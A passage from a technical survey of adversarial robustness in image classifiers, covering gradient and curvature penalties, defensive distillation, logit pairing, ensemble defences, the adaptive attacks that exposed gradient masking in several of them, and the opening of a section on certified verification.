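| WideResNet-28×10, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieves most of the robustness that adversarial training does, so low curvature seems to be a cause of robustness, though perhaps not the only one. Its developers suggest that the remaining gap comes from effects beyond the quadratic approximation or from poorly chosen settings.

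CURE does not appear to mask gradients either. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 100 lowered the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective than PGD, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Qin and colleagues later ran stronger attacks on a published CURE network. Its accuracy was about two points lower under their strongest attack (37.57%) than under their weak one (39.76%).

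### Local linearity regularisation

CURE samples the curvature at one nearby point. Qin and colleagues instead penalise γ, the worst error of the linear prediction anywhere within the budget. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) has the objective

minimise the average of ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|

where δ* is the permitted perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ are weights. The two penalties correspond to the two terms in the bound on the change in loss. Finding δ* takes an inner search, as adversarial training does, but a much shorter one.

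Two-step adversarial training searches for points where the loss is high, and it can lower the loss at the points it finds while leaving it high elsewhere. This makes the loss surface jagged, and in the paper's experiment accuracy under strong attack was 0%. LLR instead searches for jaggedness and penalises it. With two steps and no gradient term, LLR kept 44.50% accuracy.

With the full objective, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 kept 52.81% accuracy at 8/255 under an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, compared with 49.79% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR kept 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36, on the same 128 processors. The ImageNet accuracy figures are less reliable because they cover only 1,000 pictures and come from a weaker attack, as aiming at each of 1,000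 classes in turn would have taken too long. At 16/255, LLR kept 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%, and LLR's accuracy without an attack was much lower.

LLR also lost less accuracy than adversarial training as the attacks became stronger. On CIFAR-10, it lost 2.2 points between the weakest and strongest settings, compared with 5.6 for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues read this as a hint that standard adversarial training masks gradients to some extent.

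### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked far more successful than any of these penalties, and for the wrong reason. Distillation trains one network on the output probabilities of another, usually to compress a large model into a small one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to smooth the second one. Training has three steps:

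1. Train a teacher network whose softmax divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even.
2. Run the teacher on the training pictures and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, then set the temperature back to 1 for use.

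The test used a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong class while changing few pixels. Its success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gains to a reduction in the network's gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also worked against FGSM.

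That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed why the gradients were so small in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training, the softmax divides the scores by T, so the network learns scores about T times larger. Training at a temperature of 100 raised the average size of the score vector from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer shrinks these scores, and its outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient rounds to zero. This is the hundredfold scaling worked out above, which does not move the decision boundary.

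Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the scores by T before the softmax and making two minor changes. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, but the results give no sign that distillation helps.

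Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that fooled distilled networks on every image tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation slightly increased the average L2 perturbation on MNIST, from 1.76 to 2.2. In the original experiments, attack success on MNIST had fallen steadily as the temperature rose, from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 0.5% at 100. With the stronger attack, temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example (−0.05). Adversarial examples made for an undefended network also fooled the distilled one if the undefended network misclassified them by a wide enough margin.

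### Logit pairing and penalties on the scores

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Kannan and colleagues, proposed penalising the difference between a network's class scores, often called logits, for two pictures. Clean logit pairing compares two ordinary pictures. Adversarial logit pairing is added to adversarial training and penalises the squared distance between the scores for a picture and the scores for its attacked version. The paper claimed the best accuracy to date on ImageNet against both white-box and black-box attacks.

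Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6% with a targeted white-box attack, the threat model that Kannan and colleagues had specified. They also plotted the loss surface and the paths the attack takes across it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) gives a similar diagnosis in its title.

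*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) analyses the gradient of the pairing term to explain why matching the scores of a picture and its attacked version does not make a network robust. Part of the term's effect is to lower the correct class's score on the ordinary picture and raise the others, which makes the network less confident. The paper argues that this is the main effect. Label smoothing and logit squeezing, which penalises large scores directly, do much the same.

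Neither lower confidence nor the extreme confidence of a distilled network is a sign of robustness. In the two-class example, dividing every score by 1,000 reduces the loss gradient from 0.33 to 0.025 but leaves the boundary 0.1 away. A smaller loss gradient is therefore not evidence that a penalty on the scores works, though such a penalty might still help because it can change the network in other ways.

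The Max-Mahalanobis loss, which trains a network to map inputs from each class close to a fixed centre, also changes how the network scores them. Tramèr and colleagues defeated it in 2020, along with twelve other defences.

### Smooth activations and the return of the gradient penalty

After these results, most researchers regarded gradient penalties as a weak substitute for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that the penalty was sound but the earlier networks were unsuited to it. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ordinary ImageNet images with an L1 gradient penalty. Under AutoAttack, it was nearly as robust as an adversarially trained network, though the gap grew with the perturbation budget.

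| Swin Transformer on ImageNet | Unattacked | L∞ 1/255 | L∞ 2/255 | L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, had changed since the earlier attempts. The traditional choice, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is therefore 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a jump at zero. This makes the network's input gradient jump too, and gradient descent on a penalty that contains this gradient may not work. Newer functions such as GELU have nearly the same shape, but their slope changes smoothly.

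To isolate this effect, they took one ResNet-50, changed only its activation function, and trained each version with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training. With the gradient penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.82% with ReLU and 30.00% with GELU. The ReLU version also classified only 16.94% of unattacked images correctly. With adversarial training, the two versions differed by about one point under AutoAttack, at 31.60% and 32.64%. The choice of optimiser also mattered, and training broke down even on smooth networks if the initial learning rate was too high.

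A penalty that acts only at the training picture should still be open to gradient masking, since it doesn't restrain the loss a short distance away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. PGD run directly on the penalised network reduced its accuracy to 54%, compared with 63.59% for adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network. The direct attack is expected to be stronger when gradients are informative. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for both networks, from 46.66% to 39.60% for the penalised network and from 48.85% to 42.05% for the adversarially trained one.

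Measurements of curvature explain the result better than the first-order theory does. In the ordinary Swin Transformer, the largest curvature of the loss averaged about a million. The gradient penalty reduced it to 0.79, even though its objective contains no curvature term. Adversarial training gave 0.75. In a smooth network, flattening the loss at the training images evidently also flattens it around them.

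The penalty flattens the loss less completely than adversarial training does, though. Along the path of an attack, the penalised network's gradient and curvature rise faster than the adversarially trained network's, which fits with the penalised network's larger losses at 4/255. FGSM training on the same architecture collapsed part-way through, and one such network scored 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalty and FGSM training therefore behave very differently in practice, even though they agree to first order.

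The same paper includes a penalty that ignores the size of the gradient and depends only on how well the gradient lines up with the edges in the picture. Training with this penalty gave 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. A variant that used absolute values produced no robustness, because the network met the penalty's target with gradients whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel.

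### Flatness in the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. It resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbation v applies to the weights:

minimise over θ the maximum over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss at θ + v

Researchers developed it to improve ordinary accuracy, but there is reason to expect it to have some effect on robustness too. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ changes the result by Wδ, and a suitable change to W of size ‖Wδ‖ / ‖x‖ has the same effect. A network that tolerates every small change to its weights on a given picture must therefore also tolerate some changes to the picture.

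The link between flatness in the weights and flatness in the input is loose, because sharpness-aware minimisation applies one weight change to a whole batch of pictures and uses the average loss, while an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each picture. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) notes that the two are correlated in experiments, but that theory does not yet explain how one carries over to the other. The paper studies the stability of explanations, the maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction, so it is at most indirect evidence about classification under attack.

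### Which penalties give real robustness

Under stronger attacks, the accuracy of CURE and LLR fell by about two points, and that of the gradient penalty on smooth networks fell by about as much as adversarial training's did. These methods penalise the loss surface's slope or its departure from a straight line. Defensive distillation and adversarial logit pairing lost almost all their accuracy under the stronger attacks. Their penalty or training target acts on the scores or probabilities, which can change a great deal without moving the decision boundary.

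This division has exceptions. One-step adversarial training acts on the loss surface and still collapses at 8/255. The gradient penalty fails on ReLU networks, though that failure is visible in the accuracy on unattacked inputs. The tests also vary in strength. The evidence for the gradient penalty on ImageNet comes from its developers, who tested it with AutoAttack and a series of checks. For LLR, Qin and colleagues trained the adversarial-training baseline themselves, and other groups have since trained much stronger ones.

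The penalties that work appear to provide the same kind of robustness as adversarial training, though usually less of it, and to require less computation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried combining the two by applying their gradient penalty to adversarial images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 56.49%, from 56.12% with adversarial training alone.

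## Ensembles: combining several networks

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, usually by averaging their class probabilities or taking a majority vote. This usually improves accuracy on unattacked inputs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained three small networks that each misclassified between 8.3% and 8.7% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Averaging their outputs reduced the error to 6.78%.

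The argument that ensembles also resist attack has two premises. The first is that networks trained from different random starting weights make different mistakes, so a perturbation that fools one often does not fool the others. The second is that the combined prediction changes only when a perturbation fools most of the members. If both are true, an attacker needs a larger perturbation to fool the ensemble than to fool one member.

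An attacker must fool most of the members to defeat a majority vote, but not always to defeat an average. If three members give a picture scores of 2, 2 and −10, the average is −2, so one badly fooled member outweighs two correct ones. Averaging probabilities limits this effect because each member's contribution must lie between 0 and 1. The size of any gain depends on whether the members make different mistakes, which has to be tested empirically.

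### What linear members would gain

Suppose each of K members gives a picture a linear score with margin m and a gradient of length s. Changing one member's decision takes an L2 perturbation of size m/s. The average score also has margin m, so the gain from ensembling depends on the length of the average gradient. If all the gradients point the same way, the average gradient still has length s, and the ensemble is as easy to fool as a single member. If they are at right angles to one another, their sum has length s√K by Pythagoras, so the average has length s/√K, and changing the ensemble's decision takes a perturbation of size √K × m/s.

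If two networks in an ensemble each have a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough to fool either one alone. If their gradients are at right angles, fooling the average of the two takes a perturbation of length 1.41.

Real gradients fall somewhere between these extremes. Cosine similarity measures how well two of them line up, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. If every pair of members has cosine similarity c, the distance grows by a factor of

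√(K / (1 + (K − 1)c))

| Members | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1 |

When c is positive, the gain cannot exceed 1/√c, however many members the ensemble has. Even when the members' gradients are at right angles, the gain grows slowly as members are added. An L2 perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to fool the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted. Raising that distance to the usual budget of 0.5 would take about 51 members with gradients at right angles, and each would have to process every picture.

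The gain can also vanish when the norm changes. Suppose three members each use a different third of the pixels. Their gradients are at right angles, so the L2 distance needed to fool the ensemble grows by a factor of 1.73. The L∞ distance doesn't grow at all, because an L∞ attacker can change all the pixels at once by the full budget and so lower each member's score as much as if it were attacking that member alone.

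### Transferability

Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, write that researchers found transferability in 2016 even between fundamentally different kinds of classifier for handwritten digits. Transferability undermines the premise that an ensemble's members make different mistakes.

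Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer to an ordinary ensemble of five residual networks, which classified 88.9% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The attacker knew the architecture and training data but not the parameters, and made the adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble. At an L∞ budget of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the most effective attack left the target ensemble with 8.6% accuracy.

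Pang and colleagues suggest that ensemble members trained independently learn similar features, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the others. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain this shared weakness geometrically. The perturbations that fool a network form a region with many dimensions, and the regions of two networks are more likely to overlap when each has more dimensions.

Adversarial examples can transfer between two networks even when their gradients are roughly at right angles, as Adam and Speciel expect for independently trained networks. In the linear model, a perturbation along one member's gradient lowers another member's score c times as fast, where c is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, so it has to be 1/c times as long to fool both. If a perturbation of length 0.07 fools one member and the limit is 0.5, the attacker can make it about seven times longer than that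 member requires. The attack then transfers for any c above 0.14, that is, when the gradients are less than about 82 degrees apart.

Adam and Speciel propose a collaboration rating to measure how much the members' weaknesses overlap. It is the share of adversarial examples that make every member predict the same wrong class, divided by the product of the attack's success rates on the individual members. If an attack fools each of three members half the time and their errors are independent, it should fool all three about one time in eight. If it instead makes all three predict the same wrong class 40% of the time, the rating is 3.2, well above the 1 expected from chance.

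Their second measure is the share of directions that lower every member's confidence in the correct class. It is a half for a single network and 1/2ᴷ for K members with gradients at right angles, so ten members would leave about one direction in a thousand. This would help against random noise, but an attacker chooses the direction, and if the gradients are linearly independent, some direction always lowers all the scores together. With ten members and 3,072 input values, the attacker can find one using simple algebra. The √K example involves such an attacker, and it shows that an ensemble gives limited protection even when attacks do not transfer between its members.

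### Training the members to differ

Several methods train the members together and reward differences between them. Pang and colleagues' adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training rewards members for assigning different probabilities to the wrong classes. For a picture of a dog, every member should give "dog" the highest probability, say 70%, but one might divide the other 30% among car, frog and ship, and another among plane, truck and cat. A perturbation that changes one member's prediction from dog to frog should then be less likely to change the others' predictions in the same way.

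The objective is

minimise the average of (the sum of the members' losses) − αH − β log D

where α and β are weights. To compute D, the training program removes the correct class from each member's list of probabilities and scales what remains to length 1. D is the squared volume that these lists span. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two coincide. H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the ensemble is less certain. Pang and colleagues prove that this term is necessary. Without it, the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1 in every member, which leaves no wrong-class probabilities to diversify.

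An ADP ensemble of three networks misclassified 6.56% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images, slightly fewer than the ordinary ensemble, and training took only about 10% longer. Under PGD, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual one, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. On CIFAR-100, the gain at 0.01 was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3%.

Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from the entropy term. With β set to zero, which removes the explicit reward for diversity, accuracy at 0.01 was still 43.2%. Pang and colleagues point out that the entropy term alone also makes the members much more diverse than ordinary training does. But they show that the term acts on the combined prediction much as label smoothing does, and a network trained with label smoothing can have almost no robustness.

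Kariyappa and Qureshi act on the gradients directly. Their penalty is

log of the sum, over every pair of members a and b, of exp(cos(gₐ, g_b))

where gₐ is the gradient of member a's loss with respect to the picture. The expression is a smooth stand-in for the largest similarity between any two members. They replaced ReLU with a version that has a small slope for negative inputs, because ReLU makes many entries of the gradient zero and the penalty then has little to work with. They also trained on noisy copies of the pictures, so that the gradients would differ around each picture as well as at it.

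Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the penalty only against transferred adversarial examples. The accuracies below are those under the most effective of five attacks.

| Ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks (CIFAR-10) | Unattacked | L∞ 0.03 | L∞ 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| Gradient-alignment penalty | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
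| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Ensemble adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks. The trained model can be used alone, but Kariyappa and Qureshi applied the method to the members of an ensemble. It outperformed their diversity penalty at both budgets and reduced ordinary accuracy less. Some security researchers use the same name for training on several kinds of attack at once.

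Adam and Speciel doubt that pairwise similarity is the right target for more than two members. The lowest similarity that K gradients can all have with one another is −1/(K − 1), which is −1 for two members but only −0.25 for five. As K grows, this minimum approaches zero, which is roughly the similarity Adam and Speciel expect from networks trained independently with no penalty.

They also warn against treating misaligned gradients as robustness. Three ordinary networks would score better on their measure than three copies of one adversarially trained network, though the copies might well be more robust. In an extreme case, an ensemble could have one member per class, each always predicting its own class. No perturbation can fool every member, because one is always right, but the ensemble is useless.

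Two later methods address weaknesses of these penalties. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains each member on the others' weaknesses. For example, it slightly alters a picture of a cat until one member's internal features resemble those of a truck, then trains the other members to classify the altered picture as a cat. This is close to adversarial training, except that each member trains on attacks made against the others, and the main aim is to resist transferred examples.

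*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) starts from bounds on the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Having two networks' gradients at right angles limits transfer only if the networks are also smooth, because otherwise the gradients can line up a short distance from the picture. *TRS* therefore penalises both similarity between gradients and a lack of smoothness. Researchers added curvature penalties for single networks for the same reason.

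### Combining weak defences

Another way to make the members differ is to give each a different defence. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of how each worked, and found an adversarial example for every picture they tried.

The first was a feature-squeezing detector, which compares the classifier's outputs on a picture and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so the two should complement each other. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier was 0.214 with no defence, 0.945 with reduced colours and 0.205 with smoothing, so smoothing gave no protection. Evading the combined detector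 took 0.601, less than fooling the classifier with reduced colours alone.

That last comparison is surprising, since an attack on the combination also has to overcome the colour reduction. The attacks find good perturbations but not necessarily the smallest, and the two searches worked differently. Colour reduction is especially suitable for MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. Fooling the combination there took a perturbation 23.3% larger than fooling colour reduction alone.

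He and colleagues then attacked an ensemble of specialists for MNIST, which has one network for all ten digits and twenty specialists. Each specialist is trained on a subset of the digits, chosen by which digits were confused with each other under an earlier attack. A picture gets full confidence only if the general network and every specialist responsible for the predicted digit agree. The subsets form complementary pairs, so each digit belongs to ten of them, and the attacker has to fool ten specialists and the general network at once. The average perturbation was 2.50, which is 81.2% larger than for a single classifier. With eleven linear networks whose gradients were at right angles, it would have been 232% larger.

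The third combination joined three detectors designed independently by different groups, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The L2 perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which He and colleagues still judged imperceptible. Transfer between detectors helps explain the small gain. Adversarial examples made to evade the detector by Metzen and colleagues also evaded the other two 51% and 92% of the time. For examples made to evade the detector by Feinman and colleagues, the rates were 21% and 18%.

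These combinations did increase the perturbation needed for a successful attack, by a factor of about 1.6 for the detectors and 1.8 for the specialists. The linear model suggests an increase of this order for an ensemble with a few members. However, the undefended networks were so fragile that the necessary perturbation remained very small even when it nearly doubled.

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, tried the same approach with far more members. Each member applies its own transformation to the picture, such as a rotation, a shift or compression, and classifies the result with a network trained on pictures transformed that way. They built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. Error rates fell as they added members, and mixed transformations generally worked better than many versions of one. Most of these tests used attackers who did not know about the defence. In the white-box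 test, which used the one-step FGSM, the ensemble's error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's, and at the weakest setting it was no better. The large gains against unaware attackers are therefore poor evidence of how the ensemble would perform against an iterative attack through all its members.

Ensembles are also common in security software. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested 12 detectors of malware, intrusions and spam on five datasets, using 15 attacks and eight defences. Some of their ensembles combined decision trees with neural networks, which differ more in design than the members of most image ensembles. They conclude that an ensemble is not necessarily more robust than a single model, and that adaptive attacks easily defeat simple ensemble defences.

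### ADP and error-correcting codes under adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences in 2020. They included ensembles because earlier work on ensembles had mostly failed, and they wanted to test what looked like the strongest examples. ADP had no obvious mechanism for masking gradients, so they expected standard attacks to work once properly run.

Two odd results in Pang and colleagues' paper suggested that their attacks had stopped before finding the worst perturbation. At a budget of 0.02, the ADP ensemble had higher accuracy than an adversarially trained one, 30.4% against 27.8%, which Tramèr and colleagues considered fairly unlikely. A version of PGD that starts from the original picture also tended to work better than the usual version, which starts from a random point nearby. The attacks had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so they had few chances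 to recover from a step in the wrong direction.

Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages on the ensemble that Pang and colleagues had released.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble (CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.01) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per picture | 7% |
| Adding a boundary attack | 5% |
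| Repeating the boundary attack | 0% |

The boundary attack works in the opposite direction from PGD, starting from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassifies and moving along the decision boundary towards the original. Pang and colleagues had also tested several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD and tended to fail on the same pictures. The ensemble's accuracy fell to zero at a third of the usual perturbation budget, so ADP's diversity gave no measurable robustness even at that smaller budget.

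The ensemble of Verma and Swami (2019) uses error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message after some of its bits have flipped. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one bit. For example, one member might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The ensemble predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to the members' outputs. Ten classes need at least four bits, but extra bits allow the codewords to differ in more places. If any two codewords differ in at least five places, the ensemble still predicts the right class when two bits are wrong. Since the members learn different tasks, a perturbation that flips one bit should be less likely to flip the others.

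Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. They took the eventual fall towards zero as evidence that the ensemble was not masking its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it was, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do much better than guessing. The cause was the way the code combined the members' outputs, which passed through a function that squeezes them between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then softmax, and then a second logarithm in the attack's loss. This chain was so numerically unstable that the gradients were unreliable.

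Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to under 20% by removing the squeezing function and the first logarithm and using a simpler loss. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, made five attempts at each, and counted an attempt as successful if it succeeded at any step of the search. This lowered accuracy to below 5%.

*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) claims that ensembles using these codes resist adaptive attacks if their members are fully independent networks. This is partly plausible, because members that share layers also share weaknesses. But independence alone isn't enough, because adversarial examples readily transfer between separately trained networks.

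EMPIR, the third ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues defeated, combines networks with different numerical precision. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) describes such an ensemble, with one ordinary 32-bit network and two networks with 2-bit activations, one using 4-bit weights and the other 2-bit weights. Earlier work had suggested that low-precision networks are more robust, but they may only look robust because rounding can mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR by concentrating on its important components and choosing a suitable search method.

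### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The most prominent recent claim for ensembles comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Its classifier receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. It also makes predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because a perturbation designed to fool the final layer often affects earlier layers less. The members of this ensemble are therefore mostly parts of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that no single member, and no single class with unusually high scores, dominates.

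Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 48% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. That is about five points above the best figure on RobustBench. Attacks on their classifier also produced perturbations that looked like the target class to a person. Many researchers see this as a sign of real robustness, since an ordinary network's adversarial perturbations look like noise.

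Later the same year, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that both the randomness and the rule for combining scores caused severe gradient masking. Standard adaptive techniques then reduced accuracy to below 15% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at the same budget. The classifier would also have failed two of RobustBench's conditions for relying on AutoAttack, because its predictions are random and its gradients are often uninformative. The perturbations that resembled the target class were genuine, but they did not show that smaller or less meaningful changes would fail.

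### Choosing a member at random

An ensemble can also classify each input with a single member chosen at random. Prediction then takes no more computation than with one network, and the attacker has to choose a perturbation before knowing which member will classify the input.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot and colleagues, 2020) uses game theory to argue for choosing among classifiers at random. It treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the defender uses one fixed classifier, the attacker can always prepare the best perturbation against it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the data and the attacker, for any fixed classifier there is a random mixture of classifiers that does better. In a simple case, one perturbation fools member A and another fools member B, but none fools both. An attacker who knows that the defender always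 uses A succeeds every time, but succeeds only half the time if the defender tosses a coin to choose between A and B.

This advantage, like that of averaging, disappears if every perturbation that fools A also fools B. Even when the members do differ, choosing at random can be worse than averaging. For example, suppose an attacker can use perturbations of L2 length up to 1.2 against the two linear members with margins and gradient lengths of 1, whose gradients are at right angles. The average is safe, because changing its prediction takes a perturbation of length 1.41. But the attacker can fool either member alone, and a random choice between the two is then wrong half the time.

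A test can miss this, as the same example shows. For a random defence, the usual adaptive attack maximises the average loss over the random choices. Here that average is highest when the attacker divides the budget equally between the members, which lowers each margin by 0.85 and changes neither prediction. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.62 for the divided attack and 0.56 for the attack on one member. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore choose the divided attack, and the evaluator would report 100% accuracy when the true figure is 50%.

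Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed this weakness of PGD theoretically and designed an attack that avoids it by taking the individual members into account. In their experiments across several architectures, datasets and norms, random ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Earlier studies had reported the opposite because they relied on PGD against the average. The result is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which guarantees that a better random mixture exists but not that the proposed training methods find it.

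### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

The failures so far mostly concern ensembles whose members have little robustness of their own. If each member is already robust, even a modest gain from combining them could be useful. Pang and colleagues tested this with PGD-based adversarial training, and ADP raised accuracy at a budget of 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%. However, they again measured accuracy using PGD with ten small steps. The same kind of attack had given 48% accuracy for ADP alone, when the true figure was zero, so its error can be much larger than the 3.4-point gain.

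Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added defence can weaken the attack used in training, as with thermometer encoding, so the network never learns to resist a stronger one.

Zhang, Liu and Dong report a more favourable result for security software. They train a model on several attacks at once and search for the weighting of those attacks that makes it most robust. They say the resulting model withstands multiple attack methods and adaptive attacks. Their ensemble consists of attacks used in training, so the result supports adversarial training more than it supports combining models.

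Robust members may also gain less from averaging than ordinary ones. A robust network's gradients tend to follow the edges in an image more closely, so two robust networks are likely to have similar gradients. If the cosine similarity between gradients were 0.5, averaging three members would increase the L2 distance needed to change the prediction by only 22%, while tripling the computation for each prediction. A fair test would compare the ensemble with one larger adversarially trained network that uses the same total computation, and would attack all the members together with a method that has clearly converged.

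## Certificates from bounds on a network's outputs

However well an attack is run, it tries only some of the permitted inputs. A certificate has to cover all of them, which for a classifier comes down to finding a minimum. For each wrong class j, write mⱼ for the correct class's score minus the score of class j. The prediction cannot change within the budget if

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of mⱼ(x + δ) > 0, for every wrong class j

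While an attack searches for a δ that makes some mⱼ negative, a verifier computes a lower bound on each mⱼ that holds for every δ within the budget. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the input is certified. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an allowed perturbation can change. Li and colleagues call it complete if an adversarial example exists whenever it fails to certify an input. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that certifies nothing is sound, and a program that certifies every input unless random sampling finds a mistake is complete. An unsound verifier gives false assurance, while an incomplete one only certifies fewer inputs than it could. In practice, complete verifiers also leave some inputs undecided because they run out of time.

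Certified training changes how a network learns so that a verifier can later prove the finished network's predictions robust. Without such training, verification usually fails on image classifiers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training, gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds per picture on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tried 500 pictures and certified 1.2% at an L∞ budget of 2/255 and none at 8/255. The same two networks had 73.26% and 41.62% accuracy, respectively, under AutoAttack.

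### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to a linear function, and finding the minimum would be easy. But a perturbation can switch some units on or off, and n such units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a permitted input that violates a given property is NP-complete. There is therefore probably no method that is fast for every network, since one would also provide a fast way to solve thousands of other problems for which none is known.

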